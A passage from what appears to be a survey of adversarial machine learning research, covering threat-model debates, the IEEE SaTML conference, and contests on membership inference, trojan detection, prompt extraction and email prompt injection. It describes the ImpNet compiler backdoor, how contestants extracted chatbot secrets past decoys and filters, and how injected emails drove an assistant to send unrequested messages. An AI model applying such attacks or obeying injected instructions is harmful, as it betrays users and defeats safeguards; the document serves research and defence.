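- **Threat models should cover the whole system.** The usual labels are confusing even for a single model. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew everything except the training data, which another paper called "white-box".
- **Researchers should estimate costs for both sides, including human effort.** If an attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening in a year, a defence costing $50,000 a year is a bad purchase, however well it works.
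- **Companies and academics should work together.** Companies could publish outlines of their systems or pay researchers who find faults.
- **Authors should release their code, and others should treat mistakes in it as a chance to learn.** Only 51% of the papers had public code, and the authors suspected that fear of criticism was part of the reason.

They considered work on attackers with perfect knowledge appropriate for research and did not want reviewers to reject it. They criticized the field as a whole for what it had neglected. Their paper reached some of the same conclusions as Gilmer and colleagues' paper, which they described as still unpublished four years later.

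### The case for the toy problem

The reply accepts that the pixel bound is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 checklist, called it "highly limited". But they argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The logic is simple if the realistic attacker can do everything the toy attacker can. Let $S$ be the set of small changes and $R$ the larger set of realistic ones, and let $r(x')$ be 1 if the model is right about an altered input $x'$ and 0 if it is wrong. Then

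$$S \subseteq R \quad \text{implies} \quad \min_{x' \in R} r(x') \le \min_{x' \in S} r(x').$$

Giving the attacker more choices can only make the defender's job harder. If nobody can build a classifier that withstands small changes to a picture, we shouldn't expect one that also withstands cropping, disguises and new backgrounds. But a classifier that does withstand small changes may still fail against other attacks, which is why Gilmer and colleagues could defeat Mądry's network by adding a line to the picture.

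The weak point is the assumption that $S$ lies inside $R$, meaning that a real attacker can make any small change. A pirate can alter any pixel of a video, but a malware author can't change every feature of a program and still have it run. The toy attacker also knows the classifier's parameters, which a phisher normally doesn't. A classifier's failure against small changes is therefore strong evidence that it lacks general robustness, but weaker evidence that a particular criminal could exploit it.

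Defenders of worst-case testing can appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography to justify assuming that the attacker knows the system, since secrets leak and a system may stay in use for years. A test against a strong attacker also covers weaker ones, so a company that passes doesn't have to guess who will attack it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that accuracy under a strong white-box attack may overstate robustness in the true worst case, but should understate it against less informed attackers. The comparison with cryptography is limited, however, because good ciphers withstand fully informed attackers with little overhead, while the best defences for image classifiers reduced accuracy and still failed on about half of CIFAR-10 pictures.

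Carlini and colleagues also gave reasons to study the problem that don't depend on criminals. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone searching for failures may find one. Small changes also reveal a large difference between how people and classifiers process images. These are good reasons, but they don't justify the claims about security that many defence papers made in their introductions.

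The two sides disagree more directly about defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues thought these deserved more research because such attackers are common. Carlini and colleagues saw very little value in tests against attackers who don't adapt. The phishing study gives some support to both, since the attackers apparently used no gradients but did change their pages to get around detectors. A defence tested only on older tricks could fail against such attackers.

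### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. An attacker without them could make random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat. On this view, gradients mainly save the tester time. However, the paper assumes such an attacker rather than describing one the company caught.

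*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested attacks on commercial cloud services. Earlier papers had reported attacks that fooled image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacks worked less well on the commercial services, and the paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier tests.

Gradient attacks are even harder to carry out against network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't normally query the detector, and the features depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that resource-intensive defences against these attacks bring little benefit there. Its evidence for the lack of known real attacks comes from Apruzzese and colleagues and was more than three years old by then.

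Language models have changed the argument about methods. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that people still found better attacks on these models by hand than automated methods did. Text comes in separate words, so an attacker can't change it slightly in the direction of a gradient. Many successful attacks use role play or persuasion instead, and even researchers often attacked language models without gradients. But Rando and colleagues, who included Carlini and Tramèr, also restated the case for studying toy problems. They argued that the problem of small changes to images remained largely unsolved after a decade, and that there was little hope of solving vaguer problems if researchers couldn't solve precise ones.

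### Two ideas of an AI security researcher

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an AI security researcher should understand attackers' motives and budgets, and how a model fits into the system around it. Someone who knows how phishers build web pages may have more to contribute than someone who can derive a better attack algorithm. This standard favours people who work at security companies, or academics with friends there, because outsiders can rarely see production systems or records of attacks.

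Carlini and colleagues see the researcher as more like a cryptanalyst, who tries as hard as possible to refute a precise claim, whether or not any criminal would. Anyone with the skill and a copy of the defence can do this work, including a student with no industry contacts. It also leaves out much of what practitioners know, because a technique such as blurring a logo doesn't contribute to the mathematics of attacks.

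Several people did both kinds of work. Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique and the 2019 checklist, and Battista Biggio, who had helped develop gradient attacks, co-wrote both of Grosse and Bieringer's studies of practitioners. Rando and colleagues proposed that authors state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the work accordingly. That would accommodate both kinds of researcher, but a program committee would need members who could recognize a realistic attack and members who could break a defence.

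## IEEE SaTML as a separate conference, 2023 to 2026

In May 2022, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot announced the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), a new conference planned for February 2023. Security conferences, machine learning conferences and AISec already accepted papers on attacks. The founders wrote in the call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), that they wanted to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community".

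Both were insiders who already had places to publish. Papernot had been McDaniel's doctoral student, had given a keynote at AISec in 2018, and had chaired security workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. A *Keynote Announcement* (2023) for a later talk lists him as an associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and an area chair of NeurIPS. After the second SaTML, he said it was exciting that a community that had started at workshops and other conferences now had "its own home", as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*.

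### Reviewers from the wrong field

Other researchers complained about unsuitable reviewers, though the founders did not mention them in the call. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner submitted a paper on attacking neural networks with gradient descent to Euro S&P, a European security conference. One reviewer wrote a single sentence, saying roughly that it was not a computer security paper and belonged at a machine learning venue. Another found it uninteresting, and the committee rejected it. Carlini (2022) described these first reviews from memory in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, as he had not kept them. He reported that five years after publication, the paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a security conference.

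Carlini also admitted that the paper made the field seem to begin in 2014, because he hadn't read the earlier work. The reviewers he describes did not raise this, but a reviewer who knew both literatures would probably have noticed it.

Giovanni Apruzzese, first author of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", had a paper on attacks against 5G mobile networks rejected four times by top security conferences. Reviewers kept asking for dataset details that were already in the appendix. He thought reviewers knew the standard benchmarks so well that they let authors leave such details out, and were harsher on data they had never seen. He told the story at a seminar in July 2022, and Biggio and colleagues included it in their report.

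Reviewers also made the opposite mistake and accepted defences that did not work, even at security conferences. Carlini (2024) described one with "impossible claims" that was accepted at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had also accepted such a defence the year before. He broke its developers' attempted fix by changing one line of code.

Researchers whose papers are rejected have a reason to blame the reviewers, and two cases are too few to show how common the problem was. But a committee of people who work on the subject should be less likely to reject a paper as out of scope.

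### The 2022 Dagstuhl seminar

The seminar where Apruzzese spoke took place about halfway between SaTML's call for papers and its deadline. Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck organised it. Of the 24 participants Biggio and colleagues list, five came from companies and eight had papers at the first SaTML.

One working group discussed why research had so little effect on practice and concluded that experiments on real systems involved too much risk and delay for researchers and brought them too little recognition. Testing a system without its owner's consent can lead to legal trouble, and getting consent can take months. The owner may also update the system before the experiment is finished. Once the owner has fixed a published flaw, nobody can repeat the attack or try to improve on it, so the paper attracts few citations. The group gave four examples, each with fewer than 60 citations.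 It also said that researchers' "tunnel-visioning" on benchmarks left practitioners unsure how the research was useful to them.

Another group, which called its topic "Letting attackers pay for the beer", looked for a way to measure the cost of an attack. Its members included Carlini, Laskov, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock. They chose the average or median number of queries because an attacker's other costs were hard to quantify. Freeman and Roundy later co-wrote "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", in which the phishing contest showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort.

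### What each kind of paper must show

SaTML accepts three kinds of paper. These are the requirements in IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the call for 2025:

| Kind | Main text | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Up to 12 pages | Present new work, evidence or ideas |
| Systematization of knowledge (SoK) | Up to 12 pages | Consolidate and clarify a major area, or give compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief |
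| Position | 5 to 12 pages | Argue well for a view on a broader matter, such as open challenges, education or effects on society |

In the first year, an SoK paper could also qualify by offering a convincing new taxonomy. The organisers had dropped that option by 2025, perhaps because the field already had several taxonomies.

The position category helps researchers whose main point is that the field is studying the wrong problem. Apruzzese and colleagues used it for their criticism of gradient attacks. In 2026 Kevin Kuo, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith used it to argue that research on federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without pooling their data, does not serve the organisations that might use it. They based this on interviews with users, software providers and researchers. Neither paper reports a better benchmark score, which a machine learning reviewer might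 look for.

Unlike USENIX Security's current guidance, SaTML's 2023 and 2025 calls for papers do not require a threat model. They also do not require an adaptive attack or public code. The quality of the evidence in SaTML papers depends more on what individual reviewers ask for.

SaTML lets authors give talks about a paper, post a preprint and tell vendors about security flaws while the paper is under review. If they had to wait for the review to finish, a company might not learn for months that its product was vulnerable. SaTML's wording permits disclosure to vendors but does not require it, whereas the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy normally does. Preprints weaken double-blind review because a reviewer can find the authors' names by searching for the title.

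Authors whose paper another conference has rejected must attach the most recent reviews and explain how they responded, so they can't keep resubmitting the same paper until they get a lenient committee. Someone in Apruzzese's position could use the explanation to point out that the missing details were in the appendix. But the old reviews might prejudice the new reviewers, particularly if the earlier reviewers didn't understand the subject.

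The 2025 rules on language models follow those of NeurIPS. Authors may use any suitable tool to prepare a paper, but they are responsible for all of its text and figures. If a language model is an integral part of the research method, they must describe how they used it.

### Early rejection and revision

For the 2026 conference, authors had to submit by 24 September 2025, according to IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The process then had three steps:

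1. **Early rejection, 29 October.** Under the system in the 2025 call, each paper first gets two reviews. If the program chairs see no path to acceptance, they reject it without assigning more reviewers.
2. **Discussion and revision, 19 November to 3 December.** Authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages, and authors can change the paper itself. They may discuss new results that settle an open question.
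3. **Decision, 10 December.** The chairs accept or reject the paper, or invite a major revision, which goes back to the same reviewers.

The first edition already had the exchange of messages and the major revision, according to IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, but its call did not mention early rejection. The organisers said they added early rejection because of reviewers' workload.

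The two-week discussion suits papers on defences particularly well. A reviewer who suspects that an attack was too weak can suggest a stronger one, and the authors may have time to run it. Workshops in the previous decade often allowed about two weeks for the whole review process. Early rejection is riskier for an unusual paper, because two unsympathetic reviewers may be able to reject it before the discussion starts.

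### From Raleigh to Munich

| Year | Place | Invited speakers include | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Raleigh, North Carolina | Zico Kolter, Timnit Gebru, Jacob Steinhardt | 40 papers |
| 2024 | Toronto | Somesh Jha, Inioluwa Deborah Raji | 34 papers |
| 2025 | Copenhagen | Matt Turek | 1,026 pages of proceedings |
| 2026 | Munich | Monika Henzinger, Moritz Hardt, Ashia Wilson, Lorenzo Cavallaro | 21 papers on the first of three days |

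McDaniel and Papernot chaired the first program committee, Papernot and Carmela Troncoso the second, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University and Rieck the fourth. The papers listed in dblp's *SaTML 2023* average just under 18 pages. If the 2025 papers were about as long, the two volumes of the *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) would hold 55 to 60 of them, so the conference had probably grown considerably since the Toronto meeting.

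IEEE SaTML's *Program* for 2026 assigns accepted submissions "numbered #1–#123" to the first day's poster session. These numbers were probably assigned at submission, since 123 accepted papers would be hard to fit into three days at 21 a day.

Kolter opened the first conference with a look back at five years of adversarial machine learning. The AI company Arthur, whose researchers presented a paper there, recalled in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) that he disputed the argument for redefining robustness. The proposed definition would count a model as robust if it copes with ordinary changes in its data, which practitioners care about more than worst cases. Kolter showed a picture of a pig that a classifier had labelled as an airplane, and argued that models should get something so basic right even under attack. Arthur's writer was unconvinced and thought researchers should build for specific,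 useful purposes instead of trying to match everything people can do.

In Toronto, Jha spoke about watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify text or pictures made by AI. He described several ways to remove them and also discussed forgery, in which someone could write a defamatory article, add a company's watermark and blame the company's model. He thought large AI companies worried more about forgery than about removal. He also suggested using watermarks to filter AI-generated material out of future training data, which doesn't depend on stopping determined cheats.

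### Fairness, privacy and auditing beside attacks

Because SaTML covers "trustworthy" as well as secure machine learning, it accepts many papers that involve no attacker. The 2023 proceedings begin with four papers on fairness and the distribution of wealth, followed by nine mostly on privacy. Arthur described the conference as focusing on fairness and explainability "while also welcoming" adversarial machine learning, nearly the opposite of the emphasis a security researcher would have given.

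A paper from that year by Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues simulates a bank that tells rejected loan applicants what they would need to change to qualify. Some make the changes and get loans. The bank then retrains its model on their records, which moves the line between approval and refusal, and the cycle repeats. As Arthur recounts, the model's accuracy keeps declining, and someone has to bear the risk of the extra defaults. USENIX Security would probably consider the paper out of scope because it involves no adversary, only applicants following the bank's advice.

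The better reason for combining security, privacy and fairness is that they affect each other, so a committee that knew only about attacks, or only about fairness, would struggle to judge work that spans them. Julien Ferry and colleagues showed in 2023 how to exploit fairness to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes. Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll found that a popular way of making a model forget training data came at the expense of minority classes. According to posts in IEEE SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), in 2025 Kai Yao explained how private learning can introduce unfairness, and Emily Diana presented a method for keeping a system fair when its users try to game it.

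Auditing also fits between the two. In her Toronto keynote on audits, Raji said they should lead to "accountable outcomes" and not stop at evaluation. A session followed on forensic analysis, which traces what caused a model to produce a given output or fail. An investigator may not know at first whether a failure was an accident or an attack.

Such a broad programme leaves less room for research on attacks. On the last day in Copenhagen, the conference posted about 17 talks, 12 of them on privacy or fairness. Organisers group talks by subject, so one day may not be typical. In *Takeaways from SatML 2024* (2024), Robust Intelligence, a sponsor, counted fewer than five of Toronto's 34 papers as directly about the dangers of language models. After talking to participants, its representative blamed academics' lack of resources. The company sold protection for AI systems and was advertising its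 own research, but the count is easy to check and the explanation is plausible.

At the March 2026 conference in Munich, six of the 21 first-day papers were about language models or products built on them. David Wagner co-wrote two of these, both on defences against malicious text in material that a model retrieves or reads. Another paper drew on interviews and a day-long meeting with 20 Canadian heads of information security, who were most worried about data leaking through everyday use of AI assistants, people steering assistants into misuse, and fraud using faked voices. Few of their teams recorded enough about prompts and the actions of AI agents to detect an attack automatically.

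Some authors had also responded to the demand for realistic attackers. François Frankart and colleagues studied fraud detectors on Ethereum, a blockchain. An attacker there can't change a model's input features directly, only by making valid transactions, which cost money. Their attack uses gradients to find a promising way to change the features, then searches without gradients for real transactions that change them that way. It fooled one type of detector 78.4% of the time with two or three transactions, while another type resisted 85.2% of attacks.

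### ImpNet, a backdoor in the compiler

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), presented in Toronto, describes an attack through the compiler, the program that usually translates a model into instructions for a phone or server before a company deploys it there. Machine learning researchers seldom examine this stage. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor even after the data and the trained model have been checked. Ken Thompson made a similar point about ordinary software in 1984.

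The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a short mask $s$ of ones and zeros. The backdoor activates if, for some value $A$ and some starting point $\Delta$ in the input $x$,

$$x_{i+\Delta} = A \text{ where } s_i = 1, \qquad x_{i+\Delta} \neq A \text{ where } s_i = 0.$$

Suppose the mask is 100101 and $A$ is the word "and". The phrase "and then we and they and" fits, because only its first, fourth and sixth words are "and". With a longer mask, the attacker can write natural sentences around the pattern. In one demonstration, a harmful-content filter let through a threat to blow up buses because the gaps between the "and"s in the threat matched the mask. The mask also works with invisible characters, which the attacker can add to existing text.

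For images, the mask covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels. The attacker picks a low-contrast area and adjusts its values by single brightness levels around their average, a change nobody can see. One such patch on a cat's foot made a classifier label the cat a lion.

Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it adds a test for the pattern to the model's calculations. If $b(x)$ is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, the compiled model in effect computes

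$$(1-b(x))\,f(x) + b(x)\,t,$$

where $f(x)$ is the honest output and $t$ is the attacker's. The backdoor worked every time and did not change accuracy on clean inputs. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the trigger is an ordinary test in code and the model doesn't have to learn anything. The more important result is that defences which examine the training data or the weights have nothing to find.

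A defender could instead try to guess the trigger. The picture mask has 300 independent entries, so there are $2^{300}$ possibilities, far too many to search. The text trigger is much weaker. If the defender knows that it uses seven "and"s with gaps of up to nine, there are

$$9^7 \approx 4.8 \text{ million}$$

possibilities, or about 22 bits. The pattern appears nowhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would miss it. But a defender who could test 1,000 texts a second would get through the whole list in about 80 minutes. Clifford and colleagues claimed only that 22 bits would stop a "casual defender", and an attacker could make the search much harder by using more "and"s.

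Clifford and colleagues also looked for the backdoor in the compiled code of an infected language model. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, including calls to functions with revealing names. An attacker who supplied the finished program could remove those names, and 114 functions in the program already had only generic names. The researchers considered detection impractical in general but possible for someone who already knew about the attack.

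Simple countermeasures might still work, such as adding random noise to a picture or compressing it, which could destroy the trigger pattern. A cautious user could run the model with and without noise and become suspicious if the answers were completely different, though this doubles the computation. Clifford and colleagues replied that an attacker could design a trigger to survive noise, but they left this to future work. They also assessed existing defences mainly by arguing about where each one checks, rather than by experiment.

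The paper concluded that users of safety-critical models should refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. Judging it properly takes some knowledge of both compilers and backdoor defences, the combination SaTML's founders hoped to bring together.

### A common home and a small circle

Earlier researchers played a larger part in SaTML than in the machine learning workshops. Laskov, who did not help organise any of the five workshops from 2017 to 2021 compared earlier, chaired a session in Munich. Daniel Lowd, who had attacked spam filters in 2005 by adding words common in legitimate email, co-wrote a paper on guarantees against poisoning for the first proceedings. A young researcher who attends can meet people from both traditions and learn that the field began before 2014.

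The same familiarity could make the conference hard for newcomers to enter. Papernot chaired the first two program committees, the second with Troncoso, who had organised a workshop with him before. Bo Li, an organiser of several earlier workshops, co-wrote three of the 40 papers in 2023. In Munich, three participants from the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar chaired sessions, and a fourth, Rieck, chaired the program committee. Cavallaro gave a keynote and co-wrote a paper on testing Android malware detectors, which BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) describes. The account of Papernot's remark about a home came from a student he advised.

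None of this is evidence of favouritism, because people who build a field usually write many of its papers, and double-blind review hides at least some of the connections. In the first call, the organisers wrote that they might consider "broad representation" when one author submitted several papers. The 2025 call omitted that sentence. But outsiders did get in, and the first day in Munich included authors from Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, as well as one independent researcher.

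SaTML is still much smaller than the leading security conferences, such as NDSS, which accepted 265 papers for 2026. Size is a poor measure of quality, but a paper at a large conference reaches many security researchers who don't follow machine learning, and hiring committees are more likely to recognise the conference's name. The paper Cavallaro co-wrote for Munich builds on TESSERACT, a method for testing malware detectors that he and others published at USENIX Security in 2019. One example can't establish a ranking, but it fits a pattern of authors taking their biggest results to the older conferences.

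A separate conference also gives other committees somewhere to send papers they would rather not review. ASIACCS already discourages papers that focus mainly on machine learning, though there is no sign that SaTML caused this. If the larger security conferences did the same, authors would still have a good place to publish, but most security researchers would see less of their work.

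## Contests on privacy, backdoors and language models, 2022 to 2026

SaTML has hosted contests since its first meeting, and NeurIPS ran two on backdoors at about the same time. In the older contests on photographs and malware, entrants altered an input until a model got it wrong. In the newer ones, they had to work out what was in a model's training data, find a trigger hidden in its weights, or get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a bird, but in most of the newer contests only the organisers knew the right answer, so the scoring method mattered more.

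### Membership inference and false accusations

Two of the contests at SaTML 2023 were about training data. In one, run by Microsoft researchers, entrants received trained models and lists of records, and had to judge which records had been in the training data. The organisers had trained some of the models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one record. They ranked entrants by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. These rates are

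$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{members flagged}}{\text{all members}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{non-members flagged}}{\text{all non-members}}.$$

An attack scores every record, and the judges set the threshold so that the attack flags only the permitted share of non-members. They then count how many members it flags.

Suppose two attacks each try to tell 1,000 members from 1,000 non-members. Attack A has weak evidence about every record. Attack B identifies 200 of the members with certainty and guesses at random on all the other records.

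| | Accuracy | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 55% | 15% | 2% |
| Attack B | 55% | 28% | 21% |

Attack B exposes 200 people with certainty, even though the two attacks are equally accurate and both look almost harmless by that measure. The difference between them is clearest when the judges allow few false alarms.

Even a 10% limit on false positives is loose when few of the people an attacker checks were in the training data. This problem doesn't show up in a contest with equal numbers of members and non-members. If an attacker checks 10,000 patients, of whom only 100 were in the training data, attack B correctly flags 28 people and wrongly flags 990 at the 10% limit. At 1%, it correctly flags about 21 and wrongly flags 99.

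The other contest, run mainly by Google researchers, asked entrants to extract the training data itself. They received the openings of passages from a language model's training data and had to recover the exact continuations. A real attacker would often have to guess the openings too. Entrants sorted their answers by confidence, and the score depended on how many were right before the hundredth mistake, so false alarms again counted against them.

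### Backdoored image classifiers at NeurIPS 2022

The NeurIPS 2022 contest tested whether anyone can tell that a network has a backdoor without seeing the trigger. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained thousands of small image classifiers for it (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). They planted variants of the BadNets attack in many of them, keeping each altered network close to a clean one to make it harder to detect. The organisers included Bo Li and Dawn Song, who had organised several of the earlier workshops. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a submission.

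| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the class the attacker chose | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger in the picture | Overlap | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Plant backdoors that detectors miss | AUROC, lower is better | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round: detect the evasive backdoors | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

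AUROC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true trigger positions share, divided by the total area the two cover.

A team from Exness, an online broker, won the detection track by training simple models on a few summary statistics of each layer's parameters. However, the organisers had supplied 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the test networks, and someone who downloads a single network from a stranger would not have such a set. Most winning teams also used different methods for different kinds of network, so the near-perfect scores are not evidence that one detector works on every kind.

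The evasive track's scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the three detectors below an AUROC of 50, where reversing a detector's verdicts would help identify the backdoored networks. For example, a detector that ranks backdoored networks below clean ones 80% of the time has an AUROC of 20, but reversing its verdicts raises that to 80. The third detector was retrained on each team's submissions and still did no better than chance against the winning entries.

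For the final round, the organisers made new backdoored networks with the method of one of the top three evasive teams. Two teams detected them perfectly. A backdoor that fools current detectors may therefore be easy to find with later ones, which fits Papernot's point in 2018 that the attacker has to commit to a backdoor before the defender starts looking. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, a 2024 paper, tests its detector on these networks.

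### A thousand triggers in a language model

The next year's contest moved to language models. The organisers trained a model so that 1,000 chosen pieces of text, called triggers, each made it produce one of 100 target outputs, with ten triggers for each output. Entrants received the altered model, the original model, all the outputs and 200 of the triggers, and had to find the other 800.

The organisers scored them on two things: how often their triggers produced the right output, and how closely the triggers resembled the planted ones, which they called recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives these results:

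| Method | Produced the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three baselines | 3% to 5.6% | 10.5% to 13.1% |
| GCG, a gradient-based search | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| The winning team's version of GCG | 98.7% | 16.7% |

The recall scores overstate how well entrants found the planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that random text scored about 14% to 16%. Their team won the track for the smaller model, and they wrote that nobody had found the planted triggers. Entrants had found other texts that happened to force the same outputs. In the smaller model, a search that started from a planted trigger moved away from it about two times out of three, because a slightly different text worked better. A search for the strongest trigger was therefore likely to miss the planted one.

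The rise from 6.8% to 98.7% partly shows how much tuning can improve a baseline. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time GCG took to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 by improving its settings. They also complained that researchers often compared new attacks with badly tuned versions of GCG. Contest entrants have a reason to tune an existing method properly that inventors of rival methods lack.

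Entrants in a separate track had to find automated ways to make a safety-trained model produce forbidden material. The organisers ranked the top ten teams in this track by manual evaluation (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

### A secret that every chatbot gave away

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) explains the rules of a contest at SaTML 2024 in which entrants wrote both the attacks and the defences. In capture-the-flag contests, which are common in computer security, players try to steal a hidden string. Here the string was a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions.

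In the defence phase, teams protected GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 with extra instructions, a program that filtered the replies, and a second filter that used a language model. Each part could have at most 512 characters. Because a chatbot could keep its secret by refusing every request, the organisers also tested whether the defended models could still answer ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences that 39 teams submitted.

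In the attack phase, teams could practise on every defence as much as they liked, but could not see its instructions or filters. For the scored attempts, the secret was fixed and a team had ten guesses. If a team opened $n$ scored chats with a defence before guessing correctly, and $k$ teams in total broke that defence, the team earned

$$(1050 - 50n + b) \times 0.85^k,$$

where $b$ was a bonus of up to 200 points for being among the first three. A team that was first to break a defence, using four chats, would get about 890 points if nobody else succeeded. If nine other teams later broke it too, its score would fall to about 210. Attackers therefore had a reason to work on the hardest defences instead of collecting easy ones. The defence that the fewest teams broke won.

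The contest had 163 registered teams. Of the 65 that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret, and all 44 defences failed at least once. The attackers held 137,063 chats, and about 4% succeeded. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats but only 6% of the failed ones, so testing only single messages would have missed some successful attacks.

All three winning defences planted false secrets as decoys. Attackers learned to recognize the decoys and told the model to ignore them. Some also used a defence's filter to confirm that they had found the true secret, because the filter reacted only to that secret.

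This is strong evidence against short instructions and filters as defences, which many companies were using. It is weaker evidence about defences that change the model itself, because the rules excluded them. The defenders also could not change their defences once the attack phase began, whereas a company can patch its product. SaTML hosted another contest that year, on finding backdoors that make language models give harmful answers.

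### LLMail-Inject and the patched defences

The organisers of LLMail-Inject, a SaTML 2025 contest, let the defenders patch. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025) built a simulated assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages. An attacker wrote one email to the user. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved that email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant sent an unrequested message with exactly the address and content the attacker wanted.

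The contest combined four email tasks, two language models and five defence settings into 40 levels. The defence settings were spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues had published at CAMLIS; a commercial text classifier from Microsoft; TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has drifted from its task; a language model acting as judge; and all four combined. Contestants knew which defence they faced and broadly how it worked. After each attempt they also learned which steps had succeeded, information that a real attacker usually would not have.

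From December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded completely. That figure makes the assistant look safer than it was, since it counts every failed draft and every harmless email sent to probe a defence. The share of teams that eventually beat a level is more informative. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the most complex of the four tasks, in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email:

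| Defence | Teams that succeeded, of those that tried |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 32% |
| All together | 17% |

Across all four tasks, teams that beat the text classifier failed 89 times on average before succeeding, compared with 506 times for the judge. Evading detection also made attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the messages that the defences flagged, but only 4% of those they missed.

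The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks and ran a second phase for five weeks, with 218 new participants. Nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the second phase was shorter and smaller, and the organisers had changed so many things at once that they couldn't tell which had helped. The contest's combined detectors also wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 real emails from Enron, whose mail the Berkeley group had used to test SpamBayes.

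Abdelnabi and colleagues released all the submissions, including 208,095 different attack texts, and tested the collection on models that nobody had attacked during the contest. In older tests, which used a few fixed templates, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Of the contest attacks, 32% succeeded against it, compared with 58% against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5.

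The replay shows that the older tests were too easy, but not that GPT-5 was fairly safe, because the replayed attacks were aimed at other models and not adapted to GPT-5. People who attacked GPT-5 directly would probably have done better. Other researchers later ran a contest in which people attacked published defences directly.

### Spacecraft, repaired models and hacking agents in 2026

SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for the 2026 meeting in Munich. The European Space Agency's contest had two parts. In the "Impostor Hunt", entrants had to tell the output of a normal language model from that of a maliciously altered one. Emil Partow, a junior member of a Munich research centre, came second, according to MCML's *Emil Partow Takes Second Place in ESA Kaggle Competition* (2025).

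The "Trojan Horse Hunt" concerned models that forecast spacecraft measurements. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe 45 models, each with a different hidden trigger. When the trigger $T$ appears in the recent measurements $X$, the model $f$ repeats it in the forecast:

$$f(X+T) \approx f(X) + T.$$

An attacker could use this to make a model predict an event that won't happen and, in the worst case, repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode. Entrants had to reconstruct each trigger. The score was their average error as a share of the trigger's range, so lower was better.

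Ambros Marzetta, who works at the telecoms company Swisscom, won with this procedure:

1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and keep the one that the model repeats most clearly.
2. Stretch, shift and smooth the shape to improve the match.
3. Refine it further with gradients.
4. Add the shape to the measurements, see how the forecast changes, and use that change as the new shape. Repeat.

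The last step works because it leaves the true trigger's shape unchanged. It needs a good starting point because it also leaves a blank trigger unchanged.

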